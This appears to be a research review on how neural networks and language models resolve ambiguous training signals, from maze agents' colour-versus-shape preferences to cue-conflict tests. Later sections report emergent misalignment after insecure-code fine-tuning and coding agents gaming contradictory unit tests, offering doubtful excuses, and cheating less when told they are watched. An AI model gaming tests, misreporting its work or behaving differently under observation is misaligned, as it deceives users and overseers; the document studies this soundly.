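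A preference for colour seemed natural given earlier results with image classifiers. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. When the cues later disagreed, all three kinds of network they tried mostly relied on colour, and retraining from ten random starting points made little difference. They attribute this to colour being a simple cue, meaning that it takes little information to describe. On their account, far more of the parameter settings that fit the training pictures use a simple cue than a complicated one, so training is more likely to produce a network that uses a simple cue.

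If agents learn in the same way, retraining the maze agent should nearly always produce one that follows colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and found that preferences were less consistent than this.

### Vanishing lines

The original maze has a flaw that can make objects invisible to the agent. The game draws a 512 × 512 pixel picture and shrinks it to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, each square ends up two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

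This changes what the 89% should be compared with. An agent with no preference would go to whichever object it could see. If the line and the gem vanish independently, it would see only the gem in 40% of mazes and only the line in 10%. In the other half it would see both or neither and choose evenly, so it would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. The real agent's 89% is still well above this, but the evidence is weaker than a comparison with 50% suggests. Even when both objects remained visible after the shrinking, in the largest mazes they were only one to four coloured pixels, which leaves little shape to recognise.

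Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without these problems. It always had 5 × 5 squares, and it had no dead ends, so the agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects, because the original gem and line were slightly different yellows and the red line contained a few yellow pixels. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. For most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial values and its training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

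The researchers measured an agent's skill by the number of steps it took to reach an object, and its preference by which object it reached first. A trained agent averaged 4 steps and a random one 96. To estimate how often an agent reaches an object by accident, they paired a yellow line with an invisible object. An agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that reaches the gem first in 80% of runs may therefore have no interest in the line, and reach it first in the other 20% only by accident.

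The first agent trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, and so did most of the 100. Several had no preference but were just as skilful.

### When the red line turned green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. An agent that seeks yellow things should still choose the yellow gem. Many agents did, but many others now preferred the green line, and most of those were still skilled. The training was the same, and the agents still had to choose between a match in colour and a match in shape.

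The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. Each pixel has three brightness values, one each for red, green and blue, and the agent receives them as three separate pictures, or channels. Yellow has no channel of its own. A yellow pixel is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line by using the red channel, the green channel or both. Every one of these methods earns full reward in training. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

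| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour. A green line looks exactly like the training goal to this agent, so it chooses the line over the gem and appears to prefer shape. An agent that uses only the red channel can't see the green line and goes to the gem. In the green-line test, the experimenter would call the first agent a shape-seeker and the second a colour-seeker, although they differ only in which channel they use.

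Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice of channel is arbitrary and explains most of the behaviour. It can't explain all of it, because a yellow gem is as bright as a green line in the green channel. An agent that prefers the line must be responding to its shape or to some other difference in the pattern of pixels.

The maze's textured backgrounds may explain why agents had split over the green line but not over the red one. The backgrounds' colours were unevenly spread over the three channels, which could have made the goal easier to detect in one channel than in the others. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained and tested 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike.

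These agents also had to choose between a red line and a green line. Both objects had the right shape, so only the channel could determine the choice. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they used both channels. On the channel account, agents that favoured the green line should also favour the yellow gem over the red line. They tended to do so, and agents' preferences in one test accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences in the other (R² = 0.56).

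One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it had used only the green channel, it could not have detected the red line, so it had probably learned something about shape as well as a preference for green.

In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the goal appeared only in the red channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because the yellow line looks the same as the training goal in that channel. Instead, the agents split about evenly between the two, which the researchers say they can't explain. A possible clue is that these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, more often than if they had just ignored the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have taken green and blue lines for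 walls. If so, the green in a yellow line might have led some of them to avoid it.

### How much can a new seed change?

All these differences arose between agents with the same design and kind of training. To look for rarer ones, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three colour channels. Two had no preference for a white line over a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than a random agent whenever both lines were pure red, green or blue. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled.

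If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a batch of 100 runs has about an 18% chance of containing one. Retraining a few times can show which results are common, but it can't rule out an odd result in the copy that somebody uses. A search through hundreds of agents and many measurements will also turn up some oddities by chance. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its preferences were so slight that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed this cycle to statistical noise.

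### Scoring every object

Brown and Young tested each agent on every pair of 24 objects, because a single conflict between a gem and a line can't show whether an agent generally prefers colours to shapes. The objects combined four colours with six shapes. Each training goal was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. Twelve agents learned to reach one goal. Another 96 learned to reach one and then trained again with a red or black goal, which was sometimes the same object.

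Each agent had 100 runs with each of the 276 pairs. To summarise the results, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose an agent's scores are 2 for a red cross, 0.5 for a blue cross and −0.5 for a black ring. The crosses' scores differ by 1.5, so the agent should choose the red cross over the blue one with probability σ(1.5), or 0.82. It should choose the blue cross over the black ring with probability σ(1), or 0.73. Together, these two probabilities imply that it should choose the red cross over the black ring with probability σ(2.5), or 0.92. If an agent matched the first two probabilities but usually chose the ring over the red cross, no set of scores would fit its choices.

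Brown and Young used scores fitted in this way to make the predictions described earlier, for pairs they had held back. The exact accuracy, 89.73%, is an average over nearly 300 agents, including some that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It excludes pairs for which the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points.

A score measures how strongly an object attracts an agent but doesn't show which feature is responsible. Brown and Young therefore averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature. For agents trained on a single goal, shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest. Black was also the colour of the maze walls, and agents trained on black objects generalised by shape.

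There were exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. An experimenter who tested only one of these agents could have reported a preference for shape or for colour, depending on the agent.

### What the agent learned first

The agents trained on two goals in turn showed that earlier goals can survive later training. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second. Afterwards it was still drawn to blue objects and to diamonds, although neither feature had brought a reward in the second stage.

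When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first could also keep the agent from learning much about the second. Brown and Young trained an agent on a red diamond and then on a red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This makes sense because an agent that already seeks red things will reach a red cross even if it ignores the shape. A change of goal often caused a temporary drop in reward, but some agents' rewards hardly dropped when the old and new goals shared a feature.

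The order of training therefore matters when the goals share a feature. Crosses often had much less influence if they appeared in the second goal than in the first. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network with a much simpler simulated learner:

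1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. The object's own colour and shape get a 1 and the rest get a 0.
2. Give the learner ten adjustable numbers, w, and calculate the value of an object as v = φ · Sw. The table S determines how quickly training changes the value of each feature, and how far training on one feature affects the others.
3. Convert values into choices. With only the goal in the maze, the learner reaches it with probability p = σ(v). With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the proportions exp(v₁) : exp(v₂) : 1.
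4. Simulate the training by changing w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases p + τh(p). Here h(p) is the entropy of the choice, which is highest at p = 0.5, so the second term keeps the learner from becoming completely reliable. If there is a second training goal, start from the w that the first one left.
5. Compare the learner's choices with those of the real agents, adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the mismatch, and repeat.

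The last step fits 57 numbers, which are the same for all the agents. A real agent's network has 4.8 million.

The mathematics also explains the effects of order. When the goal is the only object in the maze, each step of simulated training changes w by

(1 − τv) × σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × Sᵀφ.

The first factor falls to zero when v reaches 1/τ, so learning stops there, whichever features supplied the value. Suppose 1/τ is 2, every feature starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn and have no effect on one another. Training on a red cross raises the object's value from 0 to 2, so red and cross each gain 1. But if the learner has already trained on a red diamond, red is already worth 1. The red cross's value then has to rise by only 1, so red and cross each gain 0.5.

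| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the middle row, as in the real agent, the preference for diamonds survives, the preference for red grows, and the preference for crosses stays weak. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end at 1 in either order. Brown and Young point out that this resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the food.

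Some features are easier to learn than others. The fitted model gives each feature a learning strength, which is 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for plus signs and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Three of the four training shapes are stronger than any colour, but diamonds are weaker than red or blue. In the fitted model, if all values start at zero, a red cross gets about two thirds of its value from its shape, while a red diamond gets a little over half from its colour. This matches the direction of the two exceptional agents' preferences.

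When a real agent clearly favoured one object, the full model identified it 87.7% of the time. A version that used only the last stage of training was 77.3% accurate, so earlier goals clearly matter. A version that included all the goals but not their order was 87.1% accurate, so order accounts for little of the variation across all the agents, although it can change an individual agent's preferences a great deal. The full model was less accurate, at 79.0%, when Brown and Young excluded the runs that reached neither object and predicted only the choices between the two.

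They also fitted the model using only agents with one training goal and applied it to agents with two. Its predictions were worse than before but still much better than assuming that all three outcomes were equally likely.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are described in terms of particular colours and shapes rather than colour and shape in general. Langosco and colleagues tested one pair of objects, and Brown and Young's results show that another pair could have given the opposite answer. An agent can prefer yellow gems to red lines and still tend to favour shape in general.

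The colours also differed. A red line shares one of yellow's two bright channels, so it partly matches a yellow goal. The red, green and blue in Brown and Young's mazes each used a single, separate channel, so their agents never had the choice of channels that Ramanauskas and Şimşek uncovered. Brown and Young's network also had a different design and received larger images, in which each maze square was 16 pixels wide.

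The studies' designs don't let us reconcile their results more fully. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed could change an agent's preference, so the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond may partly be luck. Brown and Young argue that having many similar training histories partly serves the same purpose as having many seeds. That is reasonable for their averages over many agents, but not for the result of a single agent. Training dozens of agents on each goal, with yellow among the colours, would test both accounts at once.

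In an earlier test that set colour against shape, the agent's choice depended on what it had practised. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained agents to read a one-word instruction in a small simulated room and bump into whichever of two objects matched it. They adapted the novel-noun task from research on children. During training, "dax" always meant a black pencil, and the agent saw no other pencils or black objects. In the test, it had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork.

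Agents that had otherwise learned eight colour words chose by colour, whether they had learned eight shape words or none. Agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that agents in the balanced case chose by colour because it is directly available in the pixels, while shape has to be worked out. The agents that chose by shape had both more shape words and no colour words, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. The results come from the best five of 16 training runs, which may hide some variation between agents.

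In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on ImageNet preferred shape to colour. In photographs of the kind of objects psychologists use with children, one network matched objects by shape 68% of the time. Across 15 copies with different seeds, the average was 63% with a standard deviation of 5 points, even though the copies classified ordinary pictures almost equally well. Hill and colleagues attribute the preference to ImageNet, which has many more categories defined by shape than by colour. Brown and Young instead cite Ritter's result as evidence that convolutional networks are inclined towards shape. They trained their own agents on goals that could be identified equally well by colour or shape, and the agents usually preferred shape, so direct access to colour in the pixels is not enough to make an agent prefer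 colour.

When a robot follows spoken or written instructions, a colour word might not direct it to a colour. *Vision-language-action models* are robot controllers built on vision-language models. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a case in which "red" went with a downward movement throughout training. When the experimenters moved the red object to the top, the word still triggered the downward movement. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports a related failure in models trained on scenes whose visual cues always matched the instruction. When the cues conflicted with the instruction, the models followed the cues.

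## Which rule does a language model learn from ambiguous examples?

In a cue-conflict test, researchers train or prompt a language model with examples that two rules label identically. They then give it cases that the rules label differently.

Suppose a prompt contains 16 restaurant reviews. The eight positive reviews all contain the word "food" and have the label 1. The eight negative ones never mention food and have the label 0. The model could label new reviews by sentiment or by looking for the word:

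| Review | Use | Sentiment rule | "Food" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful food and a kind waiter." | Example, labelled 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The room was freezing and the bill was wrong." | Example, labelled 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "A kind waiter and a lovely view." | Conflict test | 1 | 0 |
| "The food arrived cold." | Conflict test | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the tester writes 100 positive reviews without "food" and 100 negative reviews with it, and the model outputs 1 for 90 of the positive reviews and 30 of the negative ones. Its outputs match the sentiment rule in 90 + 70 = 160 of the 200 cases, or 80%, and the "food" rule in the other 20%.

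A score of 50% would be harder to interpret, because the model might be guessing or might have learned a rule that combines both features. A model that answers 1 only when a review is positive and mentions food would answer 0 to all 200 test reviews, which matches each single-feature rule half the time. A model that answers 1 when a review is positive or mentions food would answer 1 to all 200 and get the same score. Both combined rules fit all 16 examples, so the tester should report the results for positive and negative reviews separately.

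### Word overlap and grammar

An influential early test used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer when the second is "The judge paid the actor", because all of its words appear in the first sentence but the first sentence doesn't imply it.

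In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, they counted 2,158 word-overlap examples that supported the shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. Even the 261 were weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them only the first sentence contained a negation such as "not", so a model could keep the shortcut and add an exception for negation.

The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which contradict the word-overlap shortcut or one of two narrower versions of it. Four models trained on MNLI, including the pretrained language model BERT, got nearly all the pairs that fit the shortcut right. On the conflicting pairs they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that always answered yes would produce the same pattern on HANS, but it would not score well on the ordinary MNLI test, and all four models did.

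Such a failure could mean that a model can't detect grammatical structure, or that it can but uses something else. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used single-cue tests to tell these possibilities apart. They paired four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither feature. The researchers interpreted a model's choice between two features only if the model had learned to use each one alone.

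"Learning Which Features Matter" (Warstadt et al., 2020) tested versions of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, along with the public version, trained on about 30 billion. Most versions passed most of the single-cue tests. When the training examples were ambiguous, the versions trained on a billion words or fewer usually followed the surface rule. Only the public version followed the grammatical rule with some regularity, though it still often followed the surface rule. Learning to prefer grammatical features therefore took far more text than learning to detect them.

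Adding a few examples that contradicted the surface rule could reverse a model's preference for it. The billion-word models began to favour grammar when between 0.1% and 0.3% of their training examples contradicted the surface rule. Models that had read 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the million-word models never fully switched.

### What makes a rule easy to learn?

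BERT learned the word-overlap shortcut from MNLI even though 11% of the word-overlap examples contradicted it, whereas less than 1% was enough to change RoBERTa's preference. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible explanation. It proposes that the choice of rule depends on how easily the model can extract each feature after pretraining (its initial training on general text) and how much evidence separates the rules during fine-tuning (later training on a particular task).

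They measure ease of extraction by minimum description length, or MDL. A classifier learns to detect a feature from a small portion of the data, predicts the labels in the next portion, then learns from that portion too, and so on. Each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. A guess at p = 0.5 costs 1 bit, while a prediction at p = 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. A feature that the classifier learns quickly therefore has a low total. If t is the intended feature and s is a surface feature that usually accompanies it, the relative extractability of t is

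MDL(s) / MDL(t).

The evidence against s is the share of training examples in which s occurs without t.

In the simplest experiment, a small network classified sequences of numbers, and s was always the presence of the number 2. When t was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned to use t alone even if s and t predicted different labels in only 0.1% of the examples. When t was a match between the first and last numbers, relative extractability fell to about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when s predicted the wrong label in a large share of the examples.

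Lovering and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 grammar tasks. The easier t was to extract relative to s, the less evidence a pretrained model needed to perform almost perfectly. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another language model. When t was the easier feature, models could learn to use it even from completely ambiguous data.

The researchers acknowledge that these correlations don't show that extractability causes the choice. Their grammar tests also left out sentences with t but not s, which are often hard to construct. A model that had learned to require both features, like the review labeller that requires both praise and food, would therefore have passed.

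Related work supports the general account. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that classifiers favour the easier of two features more strongly as both become better predictors. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the account to training with rewards. But researchers still have no agreed definition of a simple feature, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out.

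A model may not prefer the feature that seems simpler to a person. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) found that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment to the presence of the word "food", even though checking for a word seems simpler than judging sentiment. Their design was like the restaurant example, with 16 ambiguous reviews in each prompt and 1,200 conflict cases. Pretraining may have made sentiment especially easy to extract, though they did not measure this.

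On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to follow surface features such as word overlap, while a version trained to follow instructions favored meaning. Averaged over all the tasks, the instruction-trained version followed the alternative feature, such as length or word overlap, in 30.5% of conflict cases. An instruction to use that feature raised the figure to 54.7%, and adding an explanation to each example raised it to 64.3%. Including examples where the rules gave different answers raised it to only 51.6%.

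More recent models also seem to rely heavily on meaning. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people who learned how an invented verb worked in active sentences extended the pattern to passive ones, but language models did not generalise by form. The paper argues that the models depend on similarity of meaning.

Training can still teach a model to follow a superficial cue. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) describes models trained to rate picture quality using prompts that included a numerical hint matching human ratings. The rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.878 with accurate hints and −0.011 with reversed hints. Models trained with unrelated hints stayed above 0.81 in both tests, so the task was possible without the hint. If the first models had followed only the hint, reversing it should have produced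 a clearly negative correlation, so the result near zero suggests that they also used the picture.

### One training set, several rules

Copies of the same model may learn different rules, even if extractability predicts which rule is more likely. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classification layer. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

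In the original HANS study, BERT scored 0% on these pairs. As with the maze agents, one copy's result did not reliably predict another's.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary verb. Both rules produce the same question from "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary gives a grammatical question.

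They trained 50 copies on each of several mixtures of data, and every copy was perfect on the ambiguous statements. Copies whose behaviour stabilised during training scored either 100% or 0% on the conflict cases. The others kept shifting between the rules. An average score could hide this split, as it could with the children who chose between holes and colour.

The models also practised copying statements. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 copies of the model failed to learn the grammatical rule. When every statement had one, the models strongly favoured that rule. The statements they copied therefore affected which rule they learned for questions, even though copying a statement provides no direct evidence about how to form a question.

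The pretraining seed can matter too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 copies of a small model on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. They then taught each copy to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using sets of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Accuracy on sets that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the copies' final pretraining losses differed by no more than about 5%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had much less effect.

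The copies that failed were not following a known rival rule, so this was not a cue-conflict test. But Yang and Park, unlike Lovering and colleagues, also intervened on what the models had learned. They trained two poor copies to imitate the internal representations of a good one, and accuracy on the mixed sets rose to 27% and 28%. Imitating the good copy's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. This is evidence that representations formed in pretraining can affect how a model generalises after fine-tuning.

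### Why can narrow training have broad effects?

In the tests of grammar and sentiment, the researchers chose the rival rules in advance. Fine-tuning a current model can also produce behaviour that nobody had listed as a possibility. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to coding. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

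Several rules fit the answers the model had learned from:

| Possible rule | Ordinary question | Same question in a code format |
|---|---|---|
| Write flawed code when asked for code | Normal answer | Normal answer, perhaps with flawed code |
| Harm the user | Harmful answer | Harmful answer |
| Act like a villain | Harmful or hostile answer | Harmful or hostile answer |
| Act like a villain when a request resembles the training data | Normal answer | Harmful or hostile answer |

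The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so it did not learn only to write flawed code. But it did not act like a villain everywhere, since 80% of its answers were not misaligned. Asking for answers in a Python template made misaligned answers more common, even in models that had seemed unaffected, so resemblance to the training data matters. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that patterns in training data can become triggers for a trait, so researchers may misjudge how broadly the trait generalises if they don't control for differences between test and training prompts.

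Betley and colleagues also tested whether the flawed code was enough by itself to cause broad misalignment. They trained models on the same code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for security flaws, for example for teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. But this control doesn't show whether the models trained on the original requests learned to harm users or to act like a villain. Their remarks about enslaving humans fit the villain rule better, since they give the user no harmful advice, but a general tendency to say shocking things would also explain them.

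Models' internal activity provides some evidence for the villain explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity that it calls a "toxic persona", and reports that strengthening or weakening such patterns changes how misaligned a model is. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) links similar patterns to stories about villains and domination in pretraining text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant patterns before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning uses them rather than creating them.

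This could explain why a model learns the broad rule more readily than the narrow one. If it can already represent a villain, it only needs to use that representation more. To behave badly only when writing code, it must also learn when not to use it. In Lovering and colleagues' terms, the villain would be the more extractable feature, though the persona studies did not test this with Lovering's measure.

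In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues finding that general misalignment was a more efficient and stable solution than narrow misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a similar finding, that the general solution achieves a lower loss on narrow harmful data. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule clearly improved the model's broader behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. They tried this with only one model and one dataset, so other methods might still find a narrower solution.

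Other explanations remain possible. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises persona explanations as subjective and looks instead at how similar the training data are to what the model already represents. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the model's usual assistant character becomes more villainous or the model loses its ability to keep characters apart. To distinguish these possibilities, it proposes harmful fine-tuning with an added objective that preserves how the model answers when playing other characters. If the assistant still became villainous, the change would not require the model to lose the distinctions between characters.

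### From rules to objectives

These experiments bear on objectives only as evidence that a model's earlier training can determine how it resolves an ambiguity in later training. Neither a rule for labelling reviews nor a tendency to give harmful answers is itself an objective. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and contrast it with goal misgeneralisation. Their questions don't test whether a model would keep working towards the same outcome if someone blocked its usual route.

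Warstadt and colleagues also constructed their own fine-tuning data, so they knew exactly how many examples distinguished the two rules. But developers of deployed models seldom know which objectives are consistent with their training data, and examples from an unrelated task may influence which one the model learns, as the copied statements did in Qin's experiment.

Betley and colleagues knew what was in their fine-tuning data, but its broad effect on the model's behavior still surprised researchers. On new coding requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as its training would suggest. Nobody would have had reason to suspect from those tests alone that it would also recommend enslaving humans.

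## What do conflicting demands show about a language model's goals?

Suppose a language model controls the courier robot and has instructions to take every parcel to the door with the blue label. The scanner that records deliveries is beside the leftmost door. While the label is on that door, following the instruction also produces a perfect delivery record. If someone moves the label to the third door, the model has to choose between following the instruction and keeping a perfect record.

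Many tests of language models set demands against each other in this way, as earlier tests did with colour and position. A demand can come from what the user wants, the literal wording of an instruction, a measurable score, the developer's rules, another person's interests, or the model's own continued operation. These are some of the possible conflicts:

| Demands in conflict | Example |
|---|---|
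| User's request and literal instruction | The user says to delete all old drafts, but one is the only copy of a contract |
| User's request and score | The user wants a correct program, but one test accepts only a wrong answer |
| Literal instruction and score | The instructions forbid changes to the tests, but no program can pass them unchanged |
| User's request and developer's rules | The user wants help with something that the developer prohibits |
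| Developer's rules and score | Training rewards answers that break the rules |
| User's request and another party's interest | The user wants a persuasive email to investors that leaves out something they would want to know |
| User's request and model's continuation | The user wants to see all important messages, and one recommends replacing the model |
| Literal instruction and model's continuation | The instructions say to allow a shutdown |

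An experimenter can put a blue label on a particular door, but can only convey a request in words, which the model may interpret differently than the experimenter intended. A model that seems to prefer a high score may therefore have misunderstood the request.

### Tests that contradict the specification

A unit test is a short program that runs another program on a chosen input and checks its output. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the unit tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. A correct function would fail that test, so an agent can pass only by making the function wrong about 7 or by interfering with the test. Passing therefore means that the agent followed the test instead of the specification.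 The researchers call the share of these tasks that an agent passes its cheating rate.

This reasoning holds only if no honest solution can pass the altered tests. A language model wrote the alterations, so this needed checking. For tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software, the researchers ran each altered test on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired program, and discarded the task if either passed. They could not do this for the shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, which have no standard solutions.

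The tasks come in two versions. The one-off version changes the expected answer in one test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different answer for the same input. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

These results separate following the specification from following the tests, but they don't show why an agent follows the tests. It might want a high score, or it might take the tests to be a more accurate statement of what the user wants, since programmers sometimes update a test and forget to update the description. In the one-off version, both objectives lead to the same code.

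The conflicting version makes the second explanation less plausible, because no sensible request could require two different answers to the same question. To pass one such task, GPT-5 made an error code that counted as equal to any text. That hardly looks like an attempt to work out what the program should do, though the model may still have thought the user cared most about seeing every test pass.

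An agent's explanation may not show why it chose one demand over another. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from relying on outdated settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer them. The model followed the test and justified this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

### What clearer instructions change

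Zhong and colleagues compared four instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, although doing both was impossible. Another left out the demand to pass the tests. With either instruction, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 passed more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest told the model to stop and report any flawed tests, and not to shape its code to pass them. With that instruction, GPT-5 passed 1% of the tasks and o3 passed 33%. Performance on the original tasks did not differ significantly between instructions.

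GPT-5's result fits both explanations. If the model had taken the tests to be the true request, the strict instruction corrected its mistake. If it wanted a high score, it may have wanted to obey a clear prohibition more. The 33% for o3 is harder to attribute to a misunderstanding, because the instruction described the forbidden behaviour. GPT-5's results on SWE-bench are also harder to explain that way, because the 54% came from a similarly strict instruction, and a looser instruction raised the figure only to 66%.

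The procedure may also have encouraged models to pass the tests. After a failed submission, a model received the test results and had to continue. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A model whose overriding goal was to pass would have had no reason to stop, so much of the two OpenAI models' behaviour seems to have depended on having no accepted way to give up.

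### Rates in 2026 models

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on three newer Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 (6%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60 (3%). None passed a conflicting task. Every pass came from code that treated the altered test as a special case, an approach that can't satisfy two contradictory tests.

Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the one-off tasks:

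| Added sentence | Impossible tasks passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript and check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

The notice about recording is the most informative of these. It does not change what the user wants, so it should have had little effect if Sonnet took the altered test to be the true request. However, the notice might have made the model more careful in general. Sonnet does not seem to have been trying only to avoid detection, because when Ghosh offered a second command line, falsely described as unrecorded, the model did not use it in any of the four remaining passes.

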